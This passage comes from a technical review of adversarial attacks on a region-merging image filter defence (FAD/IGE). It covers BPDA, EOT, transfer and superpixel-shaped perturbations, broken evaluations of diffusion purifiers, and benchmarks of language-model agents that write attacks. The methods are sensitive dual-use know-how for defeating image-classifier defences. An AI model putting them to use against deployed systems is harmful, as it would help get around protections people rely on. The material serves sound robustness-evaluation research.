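These perturbations are far smaller than the ℓ2 budgets of 1 to 4 used to test FAD on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image can hold five such pairs of regions, and merging all five would take a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of only about 0.17, since the squares of the norms add up. If the regions are grey, an ℓ∞ attacker can close the gap of 0.011 by shifting each one by less than a single level on the 0–255 scale.

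The filtered image changes by much more than the perturbation, which could not happen if the filter were a fixed projection. When the two regions merge, all 200 of their pixels move by 0.085 to the shared colour, so an input change of 0.08 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.2 in the output.

Adding a new region is harder. To keep a new patch separate from a large flat background at r = 0.6, the attacker has to raise its contrast to the merge limit:

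| Size of the new patch | Colour distance needed | ℓ2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.870 | 0.87 |
| 10 pixels | 0.604 | 1.91 |
| 100 pixels | 0.159 | 1.59 |

With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can brighten a patch and darken a perfectly flat background enough to create a colour distance of at most 0.109. At r = 0.7, the limit is at least 0.12 for regions of any size, so every such patch still qualifies for merging. At r = 0.8, the limit for 100 pixels drops to 0.093, and a patch of that size can survive. IGE therefore gives real protection in flat areas but much less where two regions are already close to the limit.

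Terzi and colleagues saw that, as the budget grew, attacks added small, strong patches to images or removed patches that mattered to an object's shape.

The region-averaged gradient doesn't reflect nearby merges, because it assumes the regions stay the same. It could serve as the backward pass in BPDA, but PGD might still stop just short of a merge that would erase an important edge. An attacker could search for these merges separately by listing neighbouring regions whose colour distance is close to the limit and trying each pair. IGE already computes these distances. The filter replaces a very large number of small, smooth directions with fewer smooth directions and a set of sudden jumps.

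### One merge can redirect another

A jump can also affect later merges. For example, suppose three regions of 100 pixels lie in a row and differ only in their red values, which are 0.500, 0.625 and 0.752. At r = 0.7 the limit is just under 0.126, so the first two merge. The merged region's mean is then too far from the third region's value for them to merge at r = 0.6. The filtered image has one edge, between the second and third regions.

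Now suppose an attacker lowers the red value of the first region by one level out of 255, a change of 0.04 in ℓ2 norm. The first two regions are then 0.129 apart, so nothing merges at r = 0.7. At r = 0.6 both pairs qualify for merging, and if the filter picks the closest pair, the second region merges with the third, which moves the edge by the width of a region.

Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges groups of data points and records the distance at which each merge happens, has a similar problem. *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) reports that two common versions, which compare groups by the average or the largest distance between their points, are unstable under small changes to the data. It also proves that with single linkage, which uses the smallest distance, the record of merges never changes by more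 than the data does, by a suitable measure of distance. IGE compares mean colours and adjusts for size, so none of these results applies to it directly.

Switching to single linkage would not remove the jumps either. The distance at which two regions merge would change smoothly, but the filter would still compare it with a fixed limit, so the regions would be either merged or separate. *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019) notes that single linkage also tends to join distinct groups through a thin chain of intermediate points. In an image, a narrow band of gradual shading could then merge an object with its background.

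## How an attacker gets through a filter that has no useful gradient

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when a segmentation filter processes the image before the classifier. When a pixel changes, its region number either stays the same or jumps to another whole number. The derivative of the region number is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. IGE is also a separate C++ and CUDA program, and the libraries that compute gradients for neural networks can't differentiate through outside code. An attacker who runs ordinary PGD on the whole system gets either an error message or a gradient of zeros, which leaves the attack at its starting point.

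The lack of a useful gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. A perturbation works if the classifier mislabels the filtered image, whether or not the filter is differentiable.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, each of which an attacker can get around with a known method. Steps such as rounding or segmentation leave the gradient missing or wrong. Random filters make it change between runs. Very long computations, such as a filter that runs a network repeatedly, can make it vanish or explode.

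### Running the real filter forwards and a stand-in backwards

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the filter and the classifier to get the loss, and the backward pass multiplies derivatives from the loss back to the image. In BPDA, the attacker keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces the filter's derivative in the backward pass.

The simplest replacement is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. A filter g that cleans an image usually changes it only a little, so g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

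$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

One step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real filter on the current image.
2. Run the classifier on the filtered image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
4. Move the unfiltered image along that gradient and project it back into the budget.

For example, take an image with only two values, 0.52 and 0.36, and a filter that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1. The classifier computes s = z₁² − z₂² from the rounded values z₁ and z₂, and misclassifies the image if s is above 0.2. The attacker uses s as the loss, can change each original value by up to 0.05, and takes steps of 0.02 in the direction of the gradient's sign.

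| Step | Image | Filtered image | s | Gradient at the filtered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52, 0.36 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.09 | 1.0, −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.34 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.0, −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.32 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.27 | – |

The true gradient is zero at every step, because a small change, such as from 0.52 to 0.521, still gives 0.5 after rounding. The attacker follows the stand-in gradient instead, raising the first value and lowering the second, and the classifier fails after two steps. Moving the first value from 0.52 to 0.54 had no effect by itself, but it brought the value close enough to 0.55 for the next step to push it past.

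Rounding can enlarge a perturbation. A filter that rounds each value to 3 bits keeps eight levels, 0.143 apart. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, an attacker can push about 44% of values across a rounding boundary if the values are spread evenly, and each of those values then changes by more than four times the budget.

Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker has to keep the real filter in the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both passes was many times less effective or did not work. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because the gradient at each step is slightly inaccurate.

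The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another defence attacked with BPDA, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The stand-in let each entry rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 50% accuracy under the attack designed by the defence's inventors. Under BPDA, its accuracy fell to 1% with half the budget and 0% with the full budget.

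Against a region filter, an attacker can average the gradient within each region instead of using the identity. In the earlier example of a four-pixel region with gradients of 0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, an ℓ∞ attacker who uses the identity raises three pixels and lowers one, so the region's mean moves by only half the budget. Averaging first gives all four pixels a positive gradient, and the mean moves by the full budget. A test that used only the identity could therefore make the filter look more robust than it is.

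The identity is also a worse approximation for stronger filters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that it works relatively well against mean filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image. It works much less well against purifiers that redraw the image. At a mild setting, IGE is probably similar to the blurs, but with only 20 regions in a CIFAR-10 image, its output differs greatly from its input.

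### Averaging over a random filter

Some defences pick a random crop or delete random pixels each time they run. The gradient from one run may then be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

Here f_r is the defended classifier and r stands for its random choices. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A single run gives the wrong direction half the time, and averaging ten runs reduces that to about 5%.

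Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons inside the network. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with only ten draws per step. If a filter is both random and impossible to differentiate, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

IGE has no deliberate randomness. But if the outcome of competing merges depends on which GPU thread finishes first, the same image could produce slightly different regions on different runs. An attacker would then need EOT for IGE as well.

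### Attacks without the defence's gradient

An attacker can also do without derivatives. If the system returns a probability for each class, a score-based attack nudges the image in random directions and estimates a gradient from how the loss changes. The size of the nudge matters when the filter's output jumps. In the rounding example, moving the first value from 0.52 to 0.51 or 0.53 gives 0.5 either way, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving it to 0.47 gives 0.5, and moving it to 0.57 gives 0.6. The output changes by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1, so the estimated slope is 1, which is the slope of the identity function.

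If the system returns only a label, a decision-based attack can start from a different image that already has a wrong label and move it step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Both kinds of attack treat the filter and classifier as a single black box, so it makes no difference whether the filter uses a segmentation algorithm.

Attacking through repeated queries is slow because each query runs the filter. If a filter took a tenth of a second per image, an attack with 10,000 queries would need about 17 minutes for each image it attacked. Athalye and colleagues argue that this delay shouldn't count as robustness. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, as long as both attacks succeed equally often.

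A transfer attack needs neither gradients nor queries. The attacker makes adversarial examples for a different model and tries them on the defended one. Against FAD, an attacker could train a classifier behind a bilateral filter, which also smooths texture but has an exact gradient, and hope that some of the perturbations work on IGE. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, as they were against Mądry and colleagues' network. A transfer attack that does better is a sign that the direct attack is flawed. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the inventors' direct attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

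### Total variation and quilting

The best-known test of these ideas on image filters began with Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They tried five filters on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of shades, JPEG compression, and two they thought especially promising. One of these deletes about half the pixels at random, then replaces the image with the one of lowest total variation that fits the remaining pixels. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, picked from a database of a million patches. It hides the seams with minimum graph cuts, the same kind of calculation that Vaishnavi and colleagues used to cut out traffic signs.

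Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images from each filter, much as FAD fine-tunes its classifier on filtered images. They then attacked the network with perturbations whose ℓ2 size averaged 6% of the image's. The attacker had the trained network but did not know about the filter. The last row is a network adversarially trained on one-step attacks against several models:

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | C&W ℓ2 |
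|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

Guo and colleagues noted that the attacker could see all of the adversarially trained defence but only half of each filter defence. With this unequal access, the filters appear to do much better than adversarial training against every attack with more than one step. The results looked better still when the attacker had only an ordinary ResNet-50 to work with, as a different network behind a combination of cropping, total variation and quilting kept 70% to 72% accuracy, compared with 75% on clean images.

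Guo and colleagues argued that their two favourite filters worked because both are random and hard to differentiate. They dismissed median filtering as a weak defence because an attacker can pass gradients through it. They recommended that a strong filter be "non-differentiable and randomized", which amounted to advice to mask the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues attacked all five filters a few months later. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against JPEG compression and the reduced shades, and both together against total variation and quilting. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm 1% of the image's, accuracy under the strongest defence fell from over 60% to 0%. Every attacked image received the wrong label that the attackers had picked for it at random. They acknowledged that the filters might do better against an attacker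 who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

The five filters made up one of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one in part. These are four of the six:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the inventors' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
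|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Total variation, quilting and the other filters | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which had looked strong in Kabilan and colleagues' tests on digits. BPDA succeeded against it 45% of the time. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version still had 47% accuracy under attack.

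### Why one attack is not enough

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences. One of these, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, as Guo and colleagues' total-variation filter does.

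Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences they studied. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had left the preprocessing out of the attack or had used a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to being misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues mostly made the attacks simpler, staying as close as they could to plain gradient descent on the whole defence. When a loss was hard to differentiate, they sometimes did better with score-based or decision-based attacks.

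One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, behaves somewhat like region merging. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image can abruptly change which outputs it keeps. The defence is designed to produce these jumps so that the gradient is less useful to an attacker.

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Against a region filter, the attacker has to run BPDA with a backward pass that suits region averages, and also find a way to exploit merges that are close to happening. Their warning about adversarial training applies too. If a defender trains a network through the filter using an attack that misses most adversarial examples, the network can end up less robust than one adversarially trained without the filter.

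### Diffusion models as filters

The strongest image-cleaning defences of recent years use diffusion models. DiffPure, the standard example, adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps with a network trained on natural images. Like the strength of a region filter, the amount of noise can be too high or too low. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that more noise lowers clean accuracy, while a short noising process makes the gradients easier to compute and therefore the defence easier to attack.

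Differentiating through dozens of network runs takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations and overstated the defence's robustness. *ADBM* (2024) judged previous adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and replaced them with one that used exact gradients, many random draws and many steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the defence's random choices, and concluded that the defence mainly evades attacks through randomness and has little ability to remove the perturbation.

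In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors even in the programs that earlier researchers had used to compute exact gradients. A widely used library rounded the time of each denoising step, so the backward pass could evaluate the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Other programs averaged over too few random draws, or left out part of the gradient for purifiers that use the original image as a guide. Fixing the errors lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05% in a test that cleans each attacked image only once.

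Cleaning the image once is itself a weak test. If a random purifier fails on 10% of its runs, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already raised this problem of resubmission. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times. They counted the accuracy in two ways, first requiring all ten labels to be right and then only the most common one. These are the results for DiffPure and a guided version, GDMP, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

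| Attack | DiffPure, all ten right | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten right | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.06% | 91.02% | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Exact gradient, earlier program | 36.91% | – | 31.05% | – |
| Exact gradient, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The last two rows are not fully comparable, because the earlier program used PGD and the corrected one used AutoAttack. But two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers also became much stronger with the corrected gradient. The correction reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 33.79% to 15.63% under one attack and from 22.66% to 10.16% under the other.

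Under majority voting, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy against BPDA but only 39.45% against an attack using the corrected gradient. This casts doubt on the 74.21% that Popovici reported for MSID under BPDA, since an exact gradient might lower it considerably.

The largest correction was to the result for MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the original only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the entire gradient runs through the guidance, which earlier programs had left out. With the guidance included, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote across runs and to 2.73% when every run had to be right.

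Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth, broad changes instead of pixel-level noise, and limited them by a measure of visual similarity rather than a norm. By majority vote, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. These figures can't be compared directly with the ones above, because the changes were limited in a different way. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under this attack and that its own purifier did much better. Given how DiffPure's figures have fallen, it is too early to rely on that result.

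### Language models as attackers

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, and most published filters never get one. Language-model agents that write, run and revise code could change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

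The agents worked through the same steps as a human attacker. For the 51 published defences, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful multi-step attack | 11 |

That is a success rate of 21%. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the published defences. When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a component, such as a segmentation filter, that had no obvious smooth replacement. In one case, the agent gave such a component a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The agent never found the fix when the gradient was masked.

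The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at the ICML conference gives higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and several agents combined broke 37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* describes coding agents that have since devised new attacks on language models, and these outperformed published attacks.

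The results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though the agents failed to break most of the published defences. An agent's failure to break a defence is also poor evidence that the defence is robust. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

### Checks for a sound evaluation

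A simple way to check whether an attack is missing adversarial examples is to make the perturbation budget so large that the attacker can erase the picture. A working attack should then reduce accuracy to zero, but the ten-step attack on BFNet did not.

The evaluator should also increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. If the filter is random, the evaluator should increase the number of draws in each average in the same way. A one-step attack should never beat a longer one, though one did with BFNet.

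Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs or a different model, should do no better than white-box attacks, which use the defence's full details. If 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example and PGD found none, PGD's gradient is not useful. The evaluator should count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Two attacks might each leave 60% of images correctly classified, but if they succeed on different images, the robust accuracy is 20%.

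Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences mask gradients without showing the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, which researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test.

To attack a region filter, an evaluator can try several backward passes and keep the strongest result for each image. The options include the identity, the region-averaged gradient, the gradient of a bilateral filter, and a small network trained to imitate the segmentation. None of these reliably points towards a small change that would merge two regions, so the evaluator should also run a score-based attack with perturbations large enough to make regions merge or split.

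## Perturbations shaped to follow the image's regions

A filter that averages similar pixels removes only the part of a perturbation that varies among those pixels. An attacker can therefore design a perturbation that hardly varies among them. The attacker does not need the filter's gradient or code, because they can tell roughly from the image which pixels such a filter will group.

### Smoothing the perturbation

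Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) developed attacks of this kind for a different purpose in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*. They wanted perturbations that stay invisible even when software magnifies the fine variation in an image. This magnification exposes the faint noise that ordinary attacks leave on skies and walls. Their method builds a weighted pixel graph from the original image, but applies Laplacian smoothing to the perturbation instead of the image. The perturbation is then smooth where the image is smooth, but can still change sharply across an edge.

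In the earlier row of four pixels, with brightness 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80, an attacker might want to change the pixels by +3, −1, +1 and −3 levels. With the same links and μ = 2, Laplacian smoothing turns these changes into +1.67, +0.57, +0.76 and −3. The fourth pixel's change stays the same because that pixel lies across the boundary. If a filter then averages the first three pixels, 90% of the smoothed perturbation's ℓ2 size on those pixels remains, compared with 52% for the original. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues smooth far more, at a setting roughly equivalent to μ = 330, so neighbouring pixels in a flat area receive almost the same change.

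They added smoothing to two attacks. In the PGD version, they smooth the gradient before each step. In the C&W version, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted pattern z, but adds only its smoothed form r to the image:

$$\min_z\; \lambda\lVert r\rVert_2^2 + \ell(x+r,\,y), \qquad r = S(z)$$

Here S is the smoothing, λ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts, and ℓ falls to zero once a wrong label scores higher than the right one. Because S is linear and depends only on the original image, the attack can easily pass gradients through it.

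The table gives results for Inception V3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues made the perturbations for the network alone and then put a bilateral filter in front of it. The ℓ2 sizes are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Success, no filter | ℓ2 size | Success, bilateral filter | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99% | 4.91 | 82% | 4.75 |
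| C&W, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 | 68% | 2.91 |
| PGD | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 5.14 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 95% | 5.13 |

Without the filter, smoothing appears to make the C&W attack more efficient, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. Smooth perturbations are a subset of all perturbations, so restricting the attack to them cannot lower the smallest size that works. The ordinary C&W attack must therefore have produced perturbations much larger than necessary. PGD without smoothing found successful ones with an average size of only 1.80. Smoothing raised that average to 2.10, as expected.

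The smoothed C&W attack did worse against the filter than the ordinary one, but this doesn't show that the filter is better at removing smooth perturbations, because the smoothed perturbations were 39% smaller. Both versions of C&W also search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so many of their examples lie just past the point where the label changes, and a slight further change to the image can restore the right label.

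The two PGD results are easier to compare because the perturbations were the same size. Smoothing lowered the success rate by five points, but the smoothed attack had reached only 96% without the filter, so the filter stopped very little. It didn't stop ordinary PGD at all, so smoothing could not have improved on it. The perturbations were nearly three times as large as PGD needed on the plain network. A more informative test would use perturbations small enough for the filter to stop some of the ordinary attacks.

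The filter was also mild. Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation for distance to 0.5, presumably in pixels. In a flat area, each pixel then contributes about 62% of its own new value, and independent noise keeps about 64% of its standard deviation. Averaging over a region of 100 pixels would leave 10%. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a strong region filter would perform. An attacker who included the bilateral filter in the attack would probably have done better.

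The same paper shows how misleading such a transfer test can be. PGD perturbations made for the plain network succeeded against an adversarially trained Inception V3 only 12% of the time, even with an average ℓ2 size of 10.26. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to attack the adversarially trained network directly, it succeeded every time with an average size of 3.89.

Smoothing increases the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, especially on plain images. MNIST digits have large areas of solid black and white, where the smoothed gradient differs greatly from the original. Smoothing raised the average size of a successful PGD perturbation on these digits from 1.71 to 3.36. One of the largest perturbations on ImageNet was for a photograph with flat stripes, which left few smooth patterns to choose from. This somewhat supports Terzi and colleagues' argument that having fewer directions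 makes an attack harder.

### One change for each superpixel

A stricter approach is to change every pixel in a superpixel by the same amount, as Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) do in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*. They also confine the changes to the main object. They argue that image processing easily destroys ordinary perturbations because these are noisy where photographs are smooth, and that changing the background is less useful than changing the object.

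이's Korean-language slides on the paper, also titled *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, describe the procedure. The attack divides the image into superpixels with SLIC and merges similar neighbours. Class activation mapping, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the classifier's prediction, provides a mask of the object. The attack then adjusts a list of changes, one per superpixel, using the gradient for each. This gradient is the sum of the gradients at the superpixel's pixels, so it has the same sign as their average.

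Despite these restrictions, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with several steps and full access to the network. With a single step, it did worse than an ordinary attack. Dong and colleagues then tested whether the perturbations survive processing. They used 2,000 ImageNet images that the classifier still labelled correctly after the same processing without an attack, so that the processing alone could not explain the errors.

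The clearest result is for pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its average or maximum. With blocks 5 pixels wide and a perturbation scale of 16, the superpixel attack succeeded on 79.82% of images, compared with 30.38% for the same iterative attack without superpixels. Average pooling is region filtering with square regions, and it leaves the perturbation unchanged in any block that lies inside one superpixel.

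The superpixel attack also did better after resizing. Under JPEG compression, its success rate stayed high over a much wider range as the quality setting fell from 95. Below 25, success dropped sharply for both attacks, but the superpixel attack still did better. These results are much stronger evidence than the bilateral filter test because the processing did stop most of the ordinary attacks. The perturbations were computed without accounting for the processing, so an adaptive attacker could probably do better still.

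### Searching without gradients

Superpixel Attack (Oe et al., 2023) needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. It starts by raising every value in the image by the full budget ε. It then picks a superpixel in one colour channel, reverses the direction of the change there, and keeps the reversal if the loss does not fall. The loss is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one.

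The search goes from coarse to fine. It first tries the whole image, then uses SLIC to divide it into up to 4 superpixels, then up to 16, 64, 256 and so on. With three colour channels, the passes up to 256 superpixels take at most 1,021 trials, so an attack with 1,000 trials works mostly with large pieces. On a 224 × 224 image, 256 superpixels would average 196 pixels each, which is within the range estimated earlier for IGE's sample ImageNet pictures.

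Oe and colleagues tested 19 ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. After 1,000 trials, Superpixel Attack had the highest success rate on every model. On a standard ResNet-50 it reached 87.28%, compared with 84.64% for the best existing method, which changes randomly placed squares. On one of the most robust networks, the rates were 29.90% and 28.18%. These rates include images that the model gets wrong without an attack, so they overstate how many labels the attack changed.

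None of the 19 tests used a filter in front of the model, so the gains don't come from evading one. In a separate experiment with varied SLIC settings, Oe and colleagues found that compact pieces of similar colour gave the highest success rates. An attacker might therefore choose region-shaped changes even without a filter to evade, and those changes would also tend to survive region filtering.

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) directs a similar search towards the most important superpixels. The attack hides random combinations of superpixels to estimate how much each one supports the classifier's answer, then changes those with the most influence first. It succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception V3 had classified correctly, using 72 queries on average, including those for estimating importance. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 2.62.

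Ho and colleagues report success rates of 87.2% for Superpixel Attack and 67.4% for a version of Dong and colleagues' attack. They do not give the perturbation sizes or query counts behind these figures, so the comparison may not be fair. The 67.4% is also far below the nearly 100% reported with full access to the network. They may have measured success without that access, but they do not explain the difference.

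A search needing 72 queries would reduce one practical obstacle to attacking FAD, the time spent filtering images. If IGE took a tenth of a second per image, filtering would add about seven seconds to an average attack.

### Patches made of clusters

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that an attacker places in a scene. It covers a limited area but can change the colours there by any amount. When the patch is far away, the camera blends neighbouring colours, which destroys fine patterns much as a filter does. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* deals with this by running SLIC on the patch at every training step, so that the patch consists of regions of uniform colour.

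Training requires a gradient through SLIC. The paper obtains one by assuming that a small change does not move any pixel to another cluster. In one colour channel, the derivative of the clustered image with respect to the original is then

$$A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

where A records which cluster each pixel belongs to and Γ contains the reciprocal of each cluster's size. This is exactly the averaging matrix P from the analysis of region filtering.

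The paper checks this derivative with a simple test that adjusts one image's pixels until the output of SLIC looks like a different, chosen image. Traces of the original remain visible in the adjusted pixels but vanish after clustering. The optimiser could therefore control the output even though the derivative ignores changes in cluster membership. The test did not limit the size of the changes, so it does not show how often an attack would succeed within a perturbation budget.

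The patches aim to hide people from YOLOv2, an object detector. The table gives average precision, a detection score for which lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| Earlier adversarial patch | 24.97 |
| Patch clustered only after training | 30.64 |
| Clustered during training, 4,000 clusters | 22.23 |
| Clustered during training, 3,600 clusters | 16.28 |

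The patch that went through SLIC only after training comes closest of these to testing region filtering. It still hid most people, even though it wasn't trained to withstand clustering. But the paper doesn't report the number of clusters used, and SLIC processed only the patch, not the whole photograph.

Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters did not work well, so a filter that leaves very few regions might stop such attacks. IGE left about 150 to 1,000 regions in whole ImageNet images.

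The researchers tested the effect of scale by displaying the patches on a screen in front of cardboard cut-outs of people, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The clustered patches worked better than the earlier patch at most distances, but the results were erratic and every trained patch tended to become less effective with distance. In harder trials with real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch usually failed.

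### Matching the filter's regions

None of these five papers reports a test against IGE, FAD or any other region-merging defence. Zhang and colleagues tested against a bilateral filter, and Dong and colleagues tested against resizing, pooling, two kinds of JPEG compression, total-variation smoothing and a reduction in the number of shades. The other three papers tested no preprocessing defence.

The success of such attacks against IGE would depend partly on how the attacker's superpixels line up with IGE's regions. Suppose a 100-pixel IGE region contains four of the attacker's 25-pixel superpixels, and the attacker changes them by +8, +8, +8 and −8 levels. The region's mean rises by only 4 levels. If a single superpixel covers the whole region, a change of 8 levels shifts the mean by the full 8. Perturbations made with larger superpixels therefore survive filtering better, but they give the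 attacker fewer choices. The patch paper notes the same trade-off in earlier superpixel attacks, where using more superpixels made the attack more effective but less robust.

An attacker who has a copy of IGE can avoid the mismatch by running it on the original image and using the regions it produces instead of SLIC's. Those regions may still merge or split once the attack shifts their colours. A search like Superpixel Attack would account for this, because it would run IGE itself on each region-sized change it tried.

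## Filter strength, accuracy and how far the published test can be trusted

The only published attack on FAD appears to be the one by its inventors, Terzi and colleagues, who used BPDA on three datasets, at five filter strengths and with perturbation budgets in both norms. Their results show how accuracy changes with the filter resolution r*, but also give reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough to measure robustness.

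### Fine-tuning on filtered images

Every test used a ResNet-18 classifier, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Terzi and colleagues first trained it for 150 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned it for 10 more on images filtered at r* = 0.6. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate at the start of the original training.

The network needs fine-tuning because of its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using averages recorded during training. Filtered images produce different averages, so a network trained only on unfiltered images rescales their values wrongly. Terzi and colleagues say this hurts accuracy most on complex datasets such as ImageNet.

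The researchers used the same fine-tuned network at every setting from r* = 0.4 to r* = 0.8. They acknowledge that a separate network for each setting would be best, and expect it to improve the results. The published figures therefore combine two effects. At r* = 0.4, for example, the network loses accuracy because the images contain less detail and because it was never trained on images filtered so strongly.

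### Accuracy at different filter strengths

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under ℓ2 attacks. The small, medium and large budgets are 1, 2 and 4 for the two CIFAR datasets, and 3, 5 and 10 for ImageNet. A lower r* means a stronger filter.

| Dataset | r* | Clean | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 78.45 | 70.15 | 55.37 | 21.16 |
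| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 85.06 | 73.18 | 49.80 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 89.55 | 74.48 | 33.40 | 0.00 |
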